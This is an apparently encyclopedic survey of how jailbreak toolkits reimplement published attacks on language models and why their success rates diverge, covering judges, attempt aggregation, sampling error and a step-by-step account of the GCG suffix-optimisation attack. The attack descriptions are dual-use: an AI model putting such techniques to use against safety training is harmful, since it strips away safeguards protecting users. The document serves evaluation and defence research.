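# Fidelity of attack reimplementations in shared jailbreak toolkits

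## What jailbreak toolkits do and what fidelity means

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers publish procedures for making such inputs, called jailbreak attacks, to find weaknesses and test defenses. Most attacks appear as a paper with its own code repository. A jailbreak toolkit is a shared code library that puts many attacks behind one interface, so a researcher can run all of them against the same model, on the same requests, with the same rule for judging success.

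Adding an attack to a toolkit requires someone to rewrite or adapt it. The resulting reimplementation rarely matches the original implementation exactly (the code released with the attack or, if there is none, the description in the paper). For example, a prompt may lose a line, a default setting may change, or a different model may do the scoring. These small differences can change an attack's measured success rate by many percentage points, and readers who see the number in a later paper will usually assume it reflects the strength of the attack itself.

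### Basic terms

The *target model* is the model under attack. Many attacks also use an *attacker model*, a second language model that writes or revises the prompts. A *judge* decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. It may be a rule that checks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a large model with a scoring rubric.

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that the judge counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it for a single request as

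$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the harmful request, *g* the attack and *f* the target model. The attack produces *N* prompts, the target answers each prompt *x<sub>i</sub>* with *T* tokens (words or fragments of words), and the judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Because the formula includes the judge, a new judge can change the ASR even when every prompt and response stays the same. The ASR also depends on whether attempts or requests are counted. If an attack makes five attempts at each of ten requests and succeeds once on each, its ASR is 20% by attempts and 100% by requests.

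Attacks differ in the access they need. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a *black-box* attacker as one that sees only the target's output, and a *white-box* attacker as one that also has the target's parameters, gradients and internal states. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gray-box category for attacks that also read the probabilities the target assigns to its output. A toolkit can run a black-box attack by only sending and receiving text, but for a white-box attack it must expose the model's gradients and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

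A *baseline* is an existing attack that researchers compare with a new attack or use to test a defense. A reimplemented baseline that is weaker than the original makes the new attack or the defense look better than it is.

Three kinds of attack come up throughout:

- Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens that an algorithm appends to a request and adjusts step by step. The best-known example is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the target's gradients to raise the probability that its reply opens with agreement.
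- Attacker-model search uses a second language model to write prompts, look at the target's replies and try again. PAIR does this in a loop and TAP in a branching tree.
- Persuasion prompts and templates restate a request with a persuasion technique, as PAP does, or insert it into a ready-made text such as a role-play scenario.

Much of the evidence on reimplementations comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that modern models often resist plain harmful requests better than those on which researchers first studied these attacks, although automated attacks still succeed. Success rates on the older models are evidence about the code and how success is measured, but they are a poor guide to how safe current models are.

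### From separate repositories to toolkits

The papers that introduced the first attacks tested them in incompatible ways. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten earlier papers and found nine different evaluation setups. The GCG paper used AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and counted successes by matching substrings in the response. The PAIR and TAP papers used the same 50-request subset of AdvBench and a GPT-4 judge. The PAP paper used 42 requests and a GPT-4 judge that did not see the description of the harmful behavior. The paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates prompt templates, used 100 requests and a trained classifier. An attack success rate (ASR) of 60% in one of these papers and 70% in another therefore did not show which attack was more effective.

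A researcher who wanted a proper comparison had to rebuild the competing attacks. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes that work as slow and error-prone because source code was often missing. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a released repository may need its own software environment, and changes before it accepts a new dataset or model.

HarmBench came out in February 2024 with 18 attack methods (a few of them baselines) and 33 target models. EasyJailbreak followed in March 2024 with results for 11 attacks on 10 models. AISafetyLab, released in February 2025, had 13 attacks and also included 16 defenses. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) appeared in November 2025 with 12 attacks and a main emphasis on correct code. It describes existing implementations as fragmented and often buggy. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) followed in December with 19 attacks and 29 defenses. OpenRT appeared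 in January 2026 with 37 attacks, including some that use images or teams of models. A month later, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) presented 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* that language-model agents had coded from the original papers.

The toolkits' coverage has grown faster than their adoption. *AdversariaLLM* reports that uptake of the earlier frameworks was limited and that new attack papers often still rely on purpose-built repositories. If that continues, most attacks will still be implemented first outside the toolkits, and each one added to a toolkit will have to be re-coded.

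### How a toolkit divides an attack

EasyJailbreak has the most explicit scheme for taking attacks apart. The user supplies the harmful requests, some starting templates and the models. From there Zhou and colleagues build every attack out of four kinds of component. A Mutator changes prompts, a Constraint throws out prompts that are bound to fail, an Evaluator assesses the target's response, and a Selector picks the candidates worth pursuing. TAP, the tree-search attack, uses all four:

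| Component | General role | In TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator | Produces new versions of a prompt | *IntrospectGeneration*: the attacker model writes revised prompts |
| Constraint | Removes unpromising prompts before they reach the target | *DeleteOffTopic*: a model drops prompts that have drifted from the original request |
| Evaluator | Assesses the target's response | *GenerativeGetScore*: a model gives the response a score from 0 to 9 |
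| Selector | Chooses which candidates go forward | *SelectBasedOnScores*: the highest-scoring candidates survive |

One round of the search follows the order of the table. The attacker model writes variations of the current prompts, and the search drops the off-topic ones and sends the rest to the target. A model then scores the replies, and the next round starts from the best prompts. Simpler attacks don't use every component. PAIR has a Mutator and an Evaluator but no Constraint or Selector, since it refines prompts without pruning a tree. An attack that only wraps the request in a nested story needs one Mutator and an Evaluator.

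Shared components let attacks reuse code. PAIR and TAP call the same scoring component, so any correction to it or mistake in it affects both attacks. If two original attacks scored responses with slightly different prompts, that difference is lost when both recipes call the same component.

These four slots are also just one way to divide an attack. AISafetyLab, which includes TAP as well, uses Init, Mutate, Select and Feedback, and has no separate place for a filter like TAP's off-topic check. A programmer who ports TAP to both toolkits has to divide it differently in each. Fitting an attack into a toolkit's slots doesn't show that the rebuilt version performs like the original. Zhou and colleagues list TAP among their recipes but leave it out of their table of success rates.

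HarmBench standardizes how attacks are tested. Each attack generates prompts, the target model answers them with a fixed token limit, and a common classifier judges the answers. Mazeika and colleagues kept the original code for most attacks, but they made some changes. They rewrote parts of GCG and added a caching option that makes it much faster on long inputs. Where an attack relied on a closed commercial model to write or score prompts, they substituted the open model Mixtral 8x7B to save money and make computing costs comparable. They acknowledge that this substitution can make an attack less effective.

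Jailbreak Foundry draws the dividing line in yet another place. Each attack keeps its internal logic in one small module that must follow a fixed contract. The module provides one function, which takes a harmful request and returns an attack prompt, and declares its parameters with their types and defaults. The library handles model access, message formatting, retries, logging and token counts. Datasets and the final judge are also outside the module. Attempts and restarts that are part of the search stay inside the module because they affect how often the attack succeeds.

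This arrangement saves a lot of code. For the 22 attacks with runnable original code, Fang and colleagues counted 22,714 lines in the original repositories and 9,549 in their own modules, a reduction of 58%. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario, went from 2,081 lines to 390. A few modules are longer than the originals, including the one for Mousetrap, which was a notebook that had to be turned into a proper program.

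They also report that shared library code makes up 82.5% of the average attack. The calculation adds the library's 2,014-line core to each attack, so a short module gets a high percentage almost automatically. For example, the 101-line module for DeepInception, a template attack, comes to about 95% reuse. A bigger core would raise every attack's percentage even if the attacks didn't change.

Fang and colleagues themselves treat the compression figure as a measure of engineering and reject it as a measure of fidelity. The original line counts cover whole repositories, including evaluation scripts, request wrappers, logging and data handling, and most of the savings come from replacing that scaffolding. To see what happened to the attacks proper, they separated out the core attack code in three cases:

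| Attack | Core lines, original | Core lines, reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 18 | 18 |
| ReNeLLM | 218 | 202 |
| QueryAttack | 938 | 810 |

The cores shrank far less than the repositories did, which supports Fang and colleagues' reading. Even so, a line count can show only that no large piece is missing, because a reimplementation can be as long as the original and still contain a different prompt. They use other checks for fidelity, including side-by-side code audits and reruns under the original papers' settings.

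### What a common interface can change without notice

With the changes below, the attack still runs to the end and returns a plausible ASR, whereas a missing function would stop the program with an error message.

A search attack uses a judge during the search, to decide which prompt to pursue and when to stop, and again afterwards, to compute the ASR. EasyJailbreak keeps these judges separate. Each recipe has its own Evaluator, and a single GPT-4 judge assesses the final results of all the attacks in the benchmark. A toolkit that uses one judge everywhere also changes the search. If the new internal judge is more lenient than the original, the attack stops early on responses that the final judge will reject. If it is stricter, the attack uses up its budget on prompts that had already worked. Using the same judge for both purposes can also make the attack overfit to the measure of its success,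 a problem Mazeika and colleagues found in the PAIR and TAP papers. A toolkit can also replace the attacker model, which writes the prompts. Wang and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write, mutate and plan prompts in their text-attack experiments, and a vision-language model as the attacker for image attacks that need visual understanding. Sharing one model makes comparisons between the text attacks fairer, but it overrides the attacker model used in each original paper.

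A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. The original ReNeLLM code draws a new temperature for each call, while the Jailbreak Foundry version fixes it at 0.5. In the OpenRT experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 ran at 1.0 in all its helper roles. An attack that makes many attempts relies on variety among them, so a fixed or lower temperature may narrow its search. It could also make the attack more effective, if the original's occasional high temperatures produced garbled rewrites.

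**Conversation state.** OpenRT has a switch that determines whether the target sees the earlier turns of a conversation. Attacks that escalate over several turns need it on. PAIR needs it off, because its attacker model keeps a record of past attempts while the target receives each new prompt on its own. With the switch on, the target would also see all of its earlier refusals. This mistake is easy to make because PAIR can be called either multi-turn or single-turn. Wang and colleagues name it among the multi-turn attacks in their introduction but mark it as single-turn in their table of methods. Both labels are defensible, depending on whether one counts the attacker's conversation or the target's.

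Calls to commercial models sometimes fail for technical reasons, and toolkits handle this differently. OpenRT counts a crashed attack run as an unsuccessful attack. Jailbreak Foundry retries a failed call automatically and, if it keeps failing, leaves that request out of the ASR. If 60 of 100 requests succeed, 30 are refused and 10 crash, the ASR is 60% under OpenRT's rule and 67% (60 of 90) under Jailbreak Foundry's. Retries can also change the attack itself, because retrying after a malformed or refused answer, unlike retrying after a dropped connection, gives the attack an extra attempt. Fang and colleagues' largest overshoot was 20 points above the published figure, for an attack called SATA-MLM, and they attribute part of it to stronger retries.

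### Procedural and outcome fidelity

The literature uses "fidelity" for two different properties, sometimes in the same paper, and they need separate names. Fang and colleagues report high fidelity because their success rates are close to the published ones on average. Their auditing agent also assigns a fidelity score, but it does this by reading the code without running it.

*Procedural fidelity* means that the re-coded attack matches the original in its steps, prompts, parameters and stopping rules. Researchers can check this by comparing the two programs, or by running both and comparing the prompts they produce along the way.

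*Outcome fidelity* is agreement between the two success rates under *matched settings*, meaning a test with the original paper's dataset, target model, judge and attack parameters. The difference is the *reproduction gap*:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reproduced}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}$$

A negative gap means that the reimplementation's ASR is lower than the published figure. If the settings don't match, Δ has no clear meaning, because it mixes the effects of changes in the attack with those of changes in the settings. Small gaps carry little information even when the settings match, because on a test of 50 requests, a single request moves the ASR by two points.

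A reimplementation can follow an attack's procedure closely and still produce different results. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ISA, an attack that rewords a request so that its intent looks different. The original paper reported an ASR of 72%, but the rebuilt version reached 56%. Further inspection found that the core logic already matched the reference code. The remaining likely causes were the formatting of system messages, default limits on response length, and how the program passed text between two rewriting steps.

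These details arguably belong to the procedure too, in which case ISA is a failure of both kinds. A response limit set on purpose is a parameter of the attack. But if the limit came from a software library and was never written down, a reimplementer can follow every documented step and still miss it. Procedural fidelity always depends on what counts as part of the attack, and two careful auditors may disagree about that.

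A reimplementation can easily match an attack's success rate without following its procedure if the target model is weak. Zhou and colleagues report nearly identical scores for three very different attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model with little resistance to jailbreaks: 100% for JailBroken, which applies fixed encodings and obfuscations; 100% for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and 99% for PAIR, which has an attacker model revise prompts. A version of PAIR with half its steps missing might well score about the same, and its reproduction gap would then be very small. On Llama 2 7B, a more resistant model, the same three attacks score 6%, 51% and 27%. A matching success rate is therefore much better evidence of a faithful copy when the target is resistant enough for the attack to fail.

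## Separating changes in the attack from changes in the measurement

A reimplementation may score below the published figure because someone made a mistake in the code. But toolkits usually change the test along with the code, and those changes can lower the ASR of a perfect copy. Six things can differ between the original test and the toolkit's:

- the harmful requests
- the target model's version and system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message)
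- the length of the target's responses
- the judge
- the rule for combining several attempts at one request
- the attack code

Only a difference in the attack code counts against the reimplementation. Chance also moves the result, even when all six match.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give a longer list of noise sources. Researchers often cut a dataset down, sometimes to 40 requests, without documenting which they kept. They give attacks unequal budgets and store the target's weights at different numerical precisions. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, although deployed chatbots pick tokens with some randomness. Faults in chat templates and tokenization add to the noise.

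### Requests and target model

In HarmBench, the ASR of the same attack code on the same target varied widely with the type of request. Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat and measured an ASR of 34.5% on ordinary requests, 58.0% on requests that come with a supporting text, and 3.0% on requests for copyrighted material. The copyright figure is low partly because those requests have a stricter judge, which looks for the protected text itself. The overall ASR of 32.5% depends on the mix of the three types, so it would be different in a toolkit with a different mix.

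Some request sets also contain questions that a model may properly answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 requests on which the models "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. They found that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one in ten of the requests in the political activities category. Any attack tested on such a set would have a high measured success rate even if it had no effect.

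The target's version can matter just as much. Mazeika and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June and November 2023:

| Attack | June release | November release |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46.8% | 35.0% |
| Human-written templates | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| Plain requests, no attack | 21.3% | 33.0% |

The newer release resisted the templates far better but complied with plain requests more often. A correct reimplementation of a template attack would therefore barely work on the November release. Companies also withdraw old versions, so researchers can no longer reproduce some published settings.

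System prompts have a large effect too. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR was between 71% and 85% in five setups with a system prompt, and 47% without one.

### Response length and the judge

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the target generates can by itself change the ASR by up to 30% under substring matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A longer response is more likely to contain one of the phrases, for example in a closing disclaimer, so the measured ASR falls as responses get longer. Earlier papers had not standardized the length. HarmBench fixes the limit at 512 tokens and uses a classifier that is less sensitive to length.

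Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the length effect to a bad judge. Harmful text rarely becomes harmless because the model keeps writing, so they suspect that the judge's error rate varies with length. This seems right for substring matching. A toolkit that keeps the original judge still has to keep the original length, because a different length would change the judge's errors.

To compare judges, Mazeika and colleagues had people label a set of responses. Substring matching agreed with the human labels 69.9% of the time, a ChatGLM judge 64.3%, Llama Guard (a safety classifier) 66.9%, the GPTFuzzer classifier 75.4%, GPT-4 with PAIR's judging prompt 88.4%, and HarmBench's classifier 93.2%. The last figure is probably somewhat inflated, because Mazeika and colleagues tuned the prompts behind their classifier on the same labeled set.

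Agreement also varies with the responses being judged. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 judges on 50 GCG attempts against Vicuna-13B. Human labelers had marked 31 of the attempts (62%) as successful. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. The table compares three of these judges with the HarmBench figures. Its last column gives the ASR each judge would have reported for the 50 attempts, derived from the paper's precision and recall figures.

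| Judge | Agreement, HarmBench set | Agreement, 50 GCG attempts | ASR on the 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG paper's refusal phrases | 69.9% | 64% | 98% |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 75.4% | 66% | 56% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 90% | 64% |
| Human labels | – | – | 62% |

Llama Guard was one of the worst judges on HarmBench's set and the best on the GCG attempts. The refusal phrases and the GPTFuzzer classifier were about equally accurate on those attempts, but their ASRs differ by 42 points. The classifier made mistakes in both directions, which largely canceled out. The phrase list caught all 31 successes and also passed 18 of the 19 failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation for a single attempt per request:

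$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failures that it accepts. For the phrase list, 1 × 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.38 gives the 98%.

In newer work, too, the measured ASR depends on the scoring method. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG with both a refusal-phrase check and GPT-4o. ASR was 93.3% with the phrase check and 62.6% with GPT-4o on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 68.7% and 39.9% on Llama 3.2 1B. A toolkit that replaced the phrase check with GPT-4o could therefore show a reproduction gap of about −30 points with identical attack code.

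Using one judge for both versions removes most, but not all, of this problem, because a judge's errors depend on the kind of output it scores. Beyer and colleagues applied HarmBench's classifier and another popular judge, StrongREJECT, to 5.27 million responses. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25% for individual attacks and up to 24% for individual models. If a reimplemented attack produces more garbled responses than the original, the same judge may be accurate for only one of the versions.

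*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds human labels for more than 6,000 responses to attacks run in the AdversariaLLM toolkit. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly changed versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for responses that the judge had wrongly flagged.

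The same paper reports that judges do little better than chance, but people labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals. The correction can also only lower an ASR, because nobody looked for successes that StrongREJECT had missed. The paper gives two different totals for the number of labels, 6,642 and 6,442. The change in ranking is good evidence that false positives can favor one attack over another, but the accuracy figures don't apply to a typical mix of responses.

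### How attempts are combined

Many attacks try several prompts for each request. Suppose an attack writes five, and each succeeds independently 15% of the time. The average success rate is 15%. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.15)^5 = 1-0.85^5 \approx 0.56$$

If the original paper counted an attack as successful when any of its prompts worked, a toolkit that averages over prompts will seem to have implemented the attack incorrectly, even when the implementation is faithful. This matters for persuasion attacks such as PAP, which generate several prompts per request.

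The 56% depends on the five prompts succeeding independently of one another, which is unlikely to hold exactly. The any-success rate would be 15% if all five succeeded on the same 15% of requests, and 75% if no two succeeded on the same request. Converting an average into an any-success rate therefore requires the result of every attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison. An attack called Generation Exploitation, which varies the target's sampling settings, had an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to pick the best, while GCG got a single response from its final prompt. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses per request from Llama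 2 7B with no attack prompt, and got an ASR of 83% when they counted a request as a success if any of its responses succeeded.

Papers use "Top-1 ASR" for different metrics. In one paper, it means that at least one of many attempts succeeded on a request. In the GPTFuzzer paper, it means the success rate of the single best template across all requests. A programmer who implements the wrong metric will get results that differ from the published ones without having changed the attack.

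Counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeds also inflates the success rate, because each extra attempt is another chance for the judge to make a false positive. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 64% of requests after 50 attempts each.

### Sampling error

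Even with everything matched, two runs rarely give the same ASR. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent requests, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 62% measured on 50 requests has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 13 points. Both the published and reproduced figures have this error, so the margin on the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about 19 points. A published 62% and a reproduced 45% could therefore come from identical attacks. With 200 requests per run, the margin on the difference is between 9 and 10 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 720 requests per run.

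These margins may be too narrow for some datasets, because the formula assumes that requests are independent. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench after removing near-duplicates. An attack that works on one version of a request will probably work on the others, so a large sample from AdvBench contains less information than its size suggests.

Running both versions on the same requests can narrow the margin. Requests that succeed with both versions or fail with both then cancel out, and only those with different outcomes contribute to the error. If *b* requests succeed only with the original and *c* only with the reimplementation, the standard error of the difference is

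$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the original succeeds on 31 of 50 requests and the reimplementation on 26, which is 10 percentage points lower. If seven requests succeeded only with the original and two only with the reimplementation, pairing the results by request reduces the margin of error from about 19 points to about 11. The gap is slightly smaller than that margin, so it could still be chance. Pairing helps when the same requests tend to be hard for both versions. It requires the original's result for each request, which a published average doesn't provide, so the toolkit's developers usually have to rerun the original code.

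Rerunning an attack on the same requests also gives varying results, because most attacks involve random choices. Tan and colleagues repeated each GCG attack with ten random seeds, and the ASR on the two smaller models had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same code on the same requests could differ by 14 points. It is safer to compare each version's average over several seeds than to compare one run of each.

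### Attributing a gap

A clean test changes one thing at a time. It starts with the original code and settings, because even these may not reproduce the published figure. It then makes sense to work backwards from the end of the test, where changes require the least recomputation. Testing a new judge or combination rule requires only the saved responses. Testing a new response length requires fresh responses to the saved prompts, but no new attack run. The attack code comes last because changing it requires running the attack again.

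As an invented example, suppose a paper reports 62% on 50 requests and a toolkit gets 30% with the same requests and target:

| Step | ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 62% | – |
| Rerun the original code with the original settings | 60% | −2 |
| Switch to the toolkit's judge | 44% | −16 |
| Average over attempts instead of counting any success | 38% | −6 |
| Switch to the toolkit's response length | 36% | −2 |
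| Switch to the toolkit's attack code | 30% | −6 |

The full gap is −32 points, but only 6 of those points appeared with the new code. Six points is three of the 50 requests, so the developers would need to test more requests or more seeds before looking for a bug. Without the intermediate steps, they might have searched the code for a 32-point error.

Attacks such as PAIR and GCG fit their prompts to one particular target. If the target's version or system prompt changes, replaying saved prompts only tests whether they transfer to the new setup, so the attack has to be run again from the start. It also has to be rerun if the judge that guides the search changes.

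The order of the steps can also affect the result. If the toolkit's code produces more garbled text than the original and the old judge accepts garbled text, the two versions may score the same under the old judge and far apart under the new one. Scoring both versions with both judges gives four results and reveals this effect. Testing every combination of all six differences would require 64 results, so developers have to choose the pairs most likely to interact. The judge and the attack code are a sensible first choice because judges' errors vary so much between attacks.

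The original setup is often unavailable because the target has been retired or the authors never released their code. Developers can then only match the toolkit's settings to the paper's as closely as possible and see how much of the gap closes. Any remaining gap combines the effects of coding errors and of settings that nobody could match, and developers can't separate the two using a single ASR.

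## Optimized suffixes and genetic prompt search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which uses numerical search to find suffix tokens that jailbreak a model. Published success rates for GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat range from 3% to 84%. AutoDAN, which uses genetic search over readable prompts, has scored from 0.5% to 61% on the same model.

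### How GCG works

A language model that begins its reply by agreeing will usually go on to comply. GCG therefore looks for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening as probable as possible. Each request *r* has a target reply *t*, a short phrase of *H* tokens that agrees and restates the request. The loss of a suffix *s* is the negative log probability of that reply:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p\big(t_j \mid r, s, t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}\big)$$

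A lower loss means the model is more likely to open with the target reply. Zou and colleagues made the target restate the request because a suffix optimized only for the first word of agreement could produce that word by changing the subject.

Tokens are discrete, so the program can't shift them by tiny amounts as it could with the pixels of an image. It uses the gradient to guess which swaps are worth trying, and then tests those guesses on the model. One step goes as follows:

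1. For every position in the suffix, the gradient gives an estimate of how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss. The program shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position.
2. It draws 512 candidates. Each is the current suffix with one token changed, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
3. It runs the model on all 512 candidates and computes their true losses.
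4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The original suffix has 20 tokens and the search runs for 500 steps. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each step has 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The shortlists cut these to 5,120, and the program tests about a tenth of them. Over a full run it tests 256,000 candidates.

Tiny deviations from this procedure can produce a different attack. If a programmer draws the random position once per step instead of separately for each candidate, the result is essentially AutoPrompt, an older method. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, with everything else equal, AutoPrompt had an ASR of 35%, compared with 84% for GCG. The paper's pseudocode also adopts the best new candidate even when the current suffix has a lower loss, which is easy to miss. A version that accepts only improvements would be a different search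 and could get stuck earlier. A suffix must also stay the same when converted to text and back to tokens, and some token sequences do not.

GCG can also optimize one suffix for many requests by summing the gradients and losses across them. It starts with a single request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues trained shared suffixes on 25 requests this way.

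### Settings that affect the result

Anyone re-coding GCG has to fix at least seven settings:

| Setting | Original paper | Likely effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Target reply | Agrees and restates the request | A generic opening may not lead to an answer to the request |
| Steps | 500 | More steps lower the loss, with diminishing returns |
| Candidates per step | 512 | Fewer candidates make a step cheaper but its best swap worse |
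| Suffix length | 20 tokens | A longer suffix gives the search more to adjust, at a higher cost |
| Starting suffix | A row of punctuation marks | A good start can replace much of the search |
| Stopping rule | Fixed number of steps | Stopping at the first success saves budget but relies on an internal judge |
| Suffix kept | The last one in the pseudocode, the lowest-loss one in transfer tests | The last suffix may be weaker than an earlier one |

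A lower loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on commercial models during the run. The transfer success rate rose during the first half and then started to fall, although the loss on the open models stayed low, which they took as a sign of overfitting. A toolkit that runs GCG for longer could therefore get better results on the model it optimizes against and worse results on other models.

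Suffix length has mixed effects too. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one, the ASR rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4. GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

An attack's starting point can matter more than the number of queries it uses. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared GCG with an attack that changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. The random search used a hand-tuned prompt template and began from a suffix that had already worked elsewhere. It reached a 90% success rate on Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, while GCG reached 3% with 256,000. The query count for random search excludes the work that went into the template and starting suffix, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

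EasyJailbreak's internal check for GCG is an exact match with the target prefix. This is a crude measure of success because a model can comply in other words, or produce the prefix and then refuse.

### GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues added an optional key-value cache to GCG. A language model processes text from left to right, so its intermediate results for the request are the same for all 512 candidate suffixes. The program computes these results once and reruns only the part that changes. In exact arithmetic this gives the same losses, though rounding could occasionally change which of two candidates with nearly equal losses is chosen. Zhou and colleagues went further and rebuilt GCG from EasyJailbreak's components, with a mutator that uses the gradient to propose token swaps and a selector that picks the candidate with the lowest loss. The original GCG group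 later released another version, nanoGCG, so experiments described only as using "GCG" may not have used the 2023 code.

The table below also includes a baseline run from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, who compared their own attack with GCG.

| Test | ASR | Requests | Judge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix per request | 56% | 100 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 500 steps, 512 candidates |
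| Zou and colleagues, one shared suffix | 84% | 100 new ones from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 500 steps, 512 candidates |
| Liu and colleagues | 45% | 520 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 1,000 steps |
| Zhou and colleagues (EasyJailbreak) | 46% | AdvBench | GPT-4 Turbo | Original paper's settings |
| Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | 34.5% | 200 standard requests | HarmBench classifier | About 20 minutes per request on an A100 GPU |
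| Chao and colleagues (JailbreakBench) | 3% | 100, mostly new | Llama 3 70B | 500 steps, 512 candidates |

The original paper reports more than one success rate that toolkit developers could try to match. Its overview of results gives 88% for Llama 2, the rate for a shared suffix on the 25 requests used to train it. The same suffix scored 84% on new requests, and separate suffixes for each request scored 56%. A developer who compared results from separate suffixes with the 88% figure would see a 32-point gap even if the code were perfect.

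The table can't be used to rank the implementations because the requests, the judge or the budget change from row to row. Some of the differences in results may also be due to chance. For example, the gap between Zou and colleagues' 56% and Liu and colleagues' 45% is about as large as the 95% margin of error for samples of that size.

Chao and colleagues got the lowest figure, 3%, using the default GCG implementation and settings, so a reimplementation is unlikely to explain the drop from 56%. They attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

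Harder requests probably don't fully explain GCG's lower success rate. Chao and colleagues took 18 of their 100 requests from AdvBench, the source of the original test, and GCG succeeded on only one of them. If the true success rate were 56%, a result that low would be extremely unlikely unless those 18 were much harder than average.

The judge could explain more only if many of the original successes weren't real. Chao and colleagues compared their judge with expert labels and found that it missed 5.5% of the harmful responses. The refusal-phrase check wrongly accepted 64.2% of the harmless ones, but the test set included 100 harmless questions, which a model would normally answer without refusing, so that error rate doesn't carry over to attacks on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues scored their own GCG run with both methods and found success rates of 45% with refusal phrases and 43% with a GPT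 model, a much smaller drop than Tan and colleagues found on newer models.

Two other conditions may have lowered the JailbreakBench figure. Chao and colleagues gave Llama 2 a system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful content, while Liu and colleagues used no system prompt. Chao and colleagues also cut replies off at 150 tokens and told their judge to require specific details, which a reply that short may not include. The published figures don't show how much each condition contributed.

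The versions' scores are much closer on Vicuna 13B, a weaker model. GCG scored 94% in EasyJailbreak, 87% in HarmBench and 80% in JailbreakBench.

### Reused and re-optimized suffixes

Generating GCG suffixes takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy existing ones. Zou and colleagues emphasized that their suffixes transfer to other models, which makes copying them seem safe.

*Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024) compared how different jailbreaks change a model's internal activations. In the first version, GCG had an attack success rate of only about 3% on Vicuna 13B. A reader, Jannes Elstner, pointed out that the original GCG paper had reported over 95% and asked whether the new study defined success more strictly. Panickssery replied that the team had relied too much on the claim that suffixes transfer, and had reused existing ones without optimizing them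 for the model and the request. After the team optimized a suffix for each request, GCG's results looked consistent with those of other effective jailbreaks.

The published paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, keeps both versions and tests them on the same 352 requests with the same judges:

| Target model | Reused suffix | Re-optimized suffixes |
|---|---|---|
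| Vicuna 13B | 3.1% | 85.5% |
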